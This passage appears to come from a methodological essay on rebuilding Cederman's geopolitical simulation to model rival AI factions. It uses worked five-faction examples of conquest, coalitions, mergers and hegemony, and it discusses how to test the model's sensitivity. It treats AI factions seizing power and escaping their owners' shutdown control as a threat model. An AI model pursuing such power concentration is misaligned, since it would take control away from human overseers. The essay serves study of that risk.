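The time to build the successor matters because A and B stay separate until it is ready. If C learns of their plan, it has four months to attack B before its odds get worse, which is the situation that leads to preventive war. The program should let C reconsider an attack as soon as it notices the negotiations. A and B can protect themselves with a temporary alliance, so the modeler should make alliances available before mergers. If a faction has a human owner who can shut it down, the merger should also wait for the owner's consent, and the owner may want a share of the successor's goal.

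A merged faction can still split. Blocks of instances that keep their old weights and memories are more likely to return to their old goals than instances of a newly trained successor, so the splitting rule should assign them a higher rate of conflict.

The program should record whose goals the merged faction's resources serve, as well as how much power it has. If A and B were the only factions and merged on terms that gave A's goal 69% of the resources, the effective number of factions would fall to 1 when measured by power but would still be about 1.7 when measured by the goals the resources serve. Four mergers could turn five factions into one without any conquest, and a count based on power alone would show the same hegemony as if one faction had destroyed the other four.

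## Running the revised model and checking what drives its results

A small example shows how the changed rules work together. Five AI factions, A to E, have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 units of power. The numbers are illustrative, and the example leaves out chance so that a reader can check each step by hand. In every round, the strongest faction absorbs the weakest rival it can reach, if it has at least 2.2 times that rival's power. It gains the loser's power multiplied by the conquest yield. The run ends when no rival meets these conditions.

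If the factions stand in a line in that order and can attack only their neighbors, nothing happens. A is 1.2 times as strong as B, and the largest strength ratio between neighbors is 1.5, between D and E.

If every faction can reach every other, A can attack E at a ratio of 3.0. With a yield of 0.2, A ends up with 32 units, which is 2.13 times D's power. This is just short of the threshold, so A stops and four factions remain. With a yield of 1, A takes everything in four rounds.

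| Round | Victim | Ratio | A's power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E (10) | 3.0 | 40 |
| 2 | D (15) | 2.67 | 55 |
| 3 | C (20) | 2.75 | 75 |
| 4 | B (25) | 3.0 | 100 |

Between these two yields, the outcome changes in jumps. At 0.3 or more, A can also take D, and at 0.56 or more, it can take everyone. Cederman's tax rule implies a yield of 0.43 for a war between equals, which would leave three factions, while the 0.65 from the example of captured assets would leave one.

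A faction that grows enough can absorb all its rivals even when the yield is low. If there is spare compute worth 30 units and A alone fills it with copies, A has 60 units and absorbs all four rivals at a yield of 0.2, ending with 74. A doesn't need full reach either, because it has 2.4 times B's power and can conquer its rivals one by one along the line. If all five factions share the spare compute in proportion to their power, each grows by 30% and the ratios between them stay the same, so at a yield of 0.2 A again absorbs only E.

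### When the rivals unite

With full reach and a yield of 1, A's rivals can still stop it by uniting before its third conquest.

| When the others unite | A's power | Their combined power | Result | Strength they could lose to poor coordination and still deter A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 70 | They can absorb A | 81% |
| After A's first conquest | 40 | 60 | Neither side can win | 70% |
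| After A's second conquest | 55 | 45 | Neither side can win | 44% |
| After A's third conquest | 75 | 25 (B alone) | A takes B | None |

These figures hold for a coalition and for a value merger that loses no power. If merging loses a tenth of the partners' power, as in the earlier merger example, B to E have 63 units instead of 70. This is only 2.1 times A's power, so they can no longer absorb A.

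At the start, A can attack only E, so an alliance between E and any one other faction would stop it. After the first conquest, D needs one ally. After the second, B and C can both expect an attack and have to ally with each other.

The time the rivals have to form an alliance depends on how fast A conquers. In the earlier example, noticing, negotiating and getting human approval took fourteen days. That is fast enough if each conquest takes A five days, because A completes its third on day 15. If each takes four days, A completes its third on day 12, before the alliance forms.

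In the strategy games behind Millidge's claim that coalitions would contain a leading AI, a few early wars often eliminate some players before the rest combine. The example's arithmetic supports the claim up to A's second conquest. But B may not want to help contain A, because it is in no immediate danger and outmatches E by 2.5, so it could absorb E itself. If it did so before A, at a yield of 1, it would have 35 units and could then take D, C and finally A. Players who understand how an early lead grows have a reason to become the leader as well as to stop it. Millidge notes that human players mostly play to win, whereas historical empires also cared about other things, and thinks this makes coalitions against a leader more common in games than in history.

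A winning coalition also has to divide what it captured. If B to E defeat A, lose nothing and share its 30 units equally, B has 32.5 units and E has 17.5, a ratio of 1.86, and peace holds. If they share A's power in proportion to their own, B has 35.7 and E has 14.3, a ratio of 2.5. B can then absorb E, D and C in turn, which makes it a potential hegemon, as A was.

Millidge makes an exception for extremely fast growth. If A doubled every 6 hours and its rivals every 8, as in the copying example, and everyone had enough compute, A would outmatch B alone after 21 hours and all four rivals together after 57. Forming a coalition would therefore delay A by a day and a half. The coalition can hold permanently only if A's growth advantage disappears, and Millidge expects diminishing returns to slow the leaders eventually.

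### Measuring the outcome

At the start of the example, the effective number of factions is

1/(0.30² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10²) = 4.44

After the run with full reach and a yield of 0.2, the survivors have 32, 25, 20 and 15 units, and the effective number is 3.72. This number is calculated from shares of the remaining 92 units, so it does not reflect the 8 units destroyed in the war. The program should record total power separately.

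The revised model should also record the largest faction's share of power, because the effective number of factions can be nearly the same whether or not one faction dominates. Two equal factions have an effective number of 2. One faction with 70% of the power and thirty with 1% each have an effective number of 2.03, although the large one could defeat all the others together.

After a merger, the counts by power and by goals differ. When B, C and D merge after A's first lossless conquest, the two remaining factions have 60 and 40 units, which gives an effective number of 1.92 by power. If the merged faction divides its resources among its members' goals in proportion to what each brought in, the count by goals is 3.51. If B, C, D and E merge at the start on the same terms and absorb A, the count by power falls to 1, while the count by goals is 3.63.

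A split raises both counts if the new faction has its own goal. The program can give each faction an identity number, issue a new number whenever a block breaks away or two factions merge, and log which event caused the change. A modeler can then tell whether a sole surviving faction conquered the others or merged with them.

How long a hegemony lasts also matters, especially in a model with splits, where one faction may hold everything for a few steps and then break up. Bradbury and two coauthors found a continuous range of power in Cyberworld, so any minimum share or lifetime for a hegemon is the modeler's choice. Reporting how long the leader held more than 50%, 70% and 90% of the power is safer than picking one cutoff after seeing the results.

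### Rebuilding the original first

The modeler should reproduce the original model before changing anything, because otherwise a programming error could look like an effect of AI. An online catalog of models lists pseudocode and a mathematical description for the version Cederman published in 2003, but no code, so the modeler has to rebuild it. The pseudocode of the 2001 version also needs the corrections to the attack and battle formulas.

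The sizes of wars over many runs are a better target for a rebuilt model than the 66 states at step 500, which come from one run with its own random draws. When Cederman used innovations of 5%, each tenfold increase in size cut the share of wars at least that large by a factor of about 5.6. With innovations of 15%, the factor was about 2.6, which is also the figure for real wars between 1820 and 1997. The rebuilt model should come close to both factors.

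The grid also needs a test, since its size and shape may affect the results. Pepinsky (2005), in *From Agents to Outcomes*, a review of simulations in international relations, points out that the real world has no edges and that modelers had hardly checked whether the shape of their artificial worlds affects the results. Cederman did try a larger grid of 45 by 45 squares in ten runs. The regularity in war sizes held, and the cutoff at the largest wars moved up, as expected if the smaller grid had been limiting them. A modeler can also join the opposite edges of the grid, so that every square has four neighbors and no state is protected by a corner.

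### Changing one rule, then all combinations

Once the original model works, the modeler changes one rule at a time. This shows whether each new piece of code does what it should, but it can badly mislead about causes. In the five-faction example, starting from the line with a yield of 0.2, raising the yield to 1 has no effect because A can't attack anyone. Opening the network alone causes one faction to lose its independence, but making both changes produces a hegemony.

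The remedy is to run every combination. Five changes that can each be on or off give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 versions of the model. The example is small enough to work through all of them with these settings:

| Rule | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | No spare compute | A alone fills spare compute worth 30 |
| Reach | Line | Every faction can reach every other |
| Conquest yield | 0.2 | 1 |
| Speed | Rivals can respond after one round | Rivals can respond after three rounds |
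| Mergers | None | All remaining rivals merge without loss when they can respond, if A has conquered anyone |

Without mergers, speed makes no difference here, so the first column of results stands for both speeds.

| Growth, reach and yield | Factions left without mergers | With mergers after one round | With mergers after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth, line, either yield | 5 | 5 | 5 |
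| No growth, full reach, yield 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| No growth, full reach, yield 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Growth, either reach, either yield | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A takes everything in 15 of the 32 versions. Growth has the largest effect. A wins 12 of the 16 versions with it and 3 of the 16 without it. Slow attacks combined with mergers always prevent a hegemony. Mergers that come after three rounds never prevent one, because by then A has either stopped or has only one rival left.

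The count of 15 out of 32 depends on which two values the modeler picked for each rule, so it would be a mistake to read it as a probability of about 47%. With 10 units of spare compute instead of 30, for example, A could not break out of the line.

The count of stable outcomes also depends on how the modeler defines stability. All five factions survive in only 8 of the 32 versions, while at least two survive in 17. *Balance of Power and System Stability*, a report on a simulation run over the internet, notes that no concept in international relations causes more confusion than the balance of power. A modeler should therefore define stability numerically before the first run.

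### Thresholds, order and chance

The superiority threshold needs its own series of runs. Besides his base value, Cederman tried 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 and could still produce the regular pattern of war sizes, though lower thresholds made the pattern harder to get and higher ones generally required larger innovations. In the five-faction example, with full reach and no growth or mergers, the same four thresholds give very different numbers of survivors.

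| Superiority threshold | Survivors at yield 0.2 | At yield 0.65 | At yield 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3.0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A higher threshold never reduces the number of survivors in this table, but it can in the full model. Cederman reports that too high a threshold left fewer states because there was less competition between them. The direction of the effect should therefore be tested.

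The order in which factions act can matter just as much. In Cederman's program, every state decides from the previous step, and the program shuffles the list of states whenever the map changes so that none always goes first. The example instead lets only the strongest faction attack. Suppose B moves first and takes E. At a yield of 1, a hegemony still forms, but B wins. At a yield of 0.65, B has 31.5 units, which is 2.1 times D's power, and A is only twice as strong as D. Neither can then attack, so four factions remain. If A had moved first, it would have taken everything.

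A modeler can compare three orders of action: strongest first, random, and simultaneous. Simultaneous action needs an extra rule for when two factions attack the same victim in the same step.

Chance can also undo a stand-off that looks stable. The example ends after A takes E at a yield of 0.2, which leaves A 2.13 times as strong as D. Under Cederman's attack curve, A would attack about 18% of the times it considered D. A would consider each of its three remaining rivals equally often, so the attack would come after about 17 steps on average, and A would have nearly a four-in-five chance of winning. If it won, it would have 35 units against C's 20. At that ratio of 1.75, A would attack only about once in every 100,000 times it considered C, so the stand-off would probably last for thousands of steps.

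Because of this, each version of the model needs many runs with new random seeds, the numbers that start a program's sequence of random draws. Cederman used 30 runs for each size of innovation. With 30 runs per version, if half end in hegemony, the true rate could easily be 18 percentage points higher or lower. With 400 runs, the margin is about 5 points. Testing every mix of 32 combinations, four thresholds and two update orders takes 7,680 runs at 30 per version, or 102,400 at 400 per version. A modeler with limited computing time can begin with 30 and add runs where two versions give similar results.

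The new seeds should also produce new starting positions. Cederman's repetitions all began from the same 66 states, so they show the effect of chance after step 500 but not the effect of the starting map. Small differences at the start can decide the outcome. If E begins with 14 units instead of 10, A is only 2.14 times as strong and never makes its first conquest, even with full reach and a yield of 1.

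### Parameters chosen to keep many states alive

Cederman reports that the first 500 steps needed precise tuning to leave many states standing, and that calibration was difficult. The aim was a system that "simmers" without "boiling over", with some large wars but not so much fighting that separate wars could no longer be told apart. The superiority threshold and the tax rule both served this purpose.

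Cederman had a good reason for this. He was studying the sizes of wars, and a world with only a few states has too few wars to measure. But he also says that the regularity in war sizes should appear over a wide range of settings, because otherwise its match with history could be a coincidence. He says the range in this model is probably too narrow, and he leaves a thorough test of the settings to later work.

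The tuning is a more serious problem when the question is how many AI factions would survive, because the original settings were chosen partly to keep the number of survivors high. A run of the original model that ends with many states is therefore no evidence that rivals tend to balance one another.

The tuning can also exaggerate the effect of AI. If a modeler chooses starting settings because many states survive under them, the number of survivors has more room to fall than to rise, so an arbitrary change is likely to reduce it. A modeler can check for this by preparing several starting versions, such as ones that typically leave 60, 20 and 5 states, and making the same changes to each. If faster copying leads to hegemony only in the version tuned to leave 60, the starting settings explain part of the result.

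### Signs of a built-in result

Pepinsky describes how a simulation can come to confirm what its author already believed. When a run ends in a way that looks wrong, such as a world without war, the modeler can change the parameters or the basic assumptions until the outcome looks right. It is then almost impossible to tell whether the model explains anything. Simulated data cannot test the theory behind the model's rules because they reflect that theory. There is also no agreed standard for how much a result may change with the settings before a reader should reject it.

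A very different model might match history equally well, so a close match is not enough either. Pepinsky imagines a world where each ruler alone decides on war and becomes less willing to continue as the war grows. With suitable assumptions about the rulers' preferences, this model produces the same pattern of many small wars and few large ones, without a grid, conquest or technology. Pepinsky considers those assumptions wildly inaccurate and asks whether the same objection applies to a simulation with equally false ones.

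Cederman defends such models on the grounds that they expose mistakes in reasoning and show under which conditions a claim would hold. Pepinsky agrees that this is useful but warns against confusing an analogy with an analysis. In the five-faction example, full reach does not lead to hegemony at a yield of 0.2. This result refutes the idea that it always does, but the example cannot show what the yield would be.

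Tuning is harder to detect in simulations of AI factions because there is no history to compare the results with. A modeler who expects a single winner could settle on a yield of 0.6 after trying 0.5, one who expects a balance could do the reverse, and both values would look reasonable. The best protection is to fix the ranges and outcome measures in advance and publish every setting tried. The modeler can also ask someone who expects the opposite result to choose a set of values.

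Some built-in results can be seen by reading the rules. In the five-faction example, only the strongest faction may attack, so without mergers only A can win. Factions cannot split, so any hegemony is permanent, as it would be in the villages model without secession. A modeler can test how much depends on this by adding a split and rerunning the model. If a block of 25 units breaks away from A after its third lossless conquest, the three factions have 50, 25 and 25 units. The largest ratio is then 2.0, so A cannot make its fourth conquest, and the run ends with three factions instead of one.
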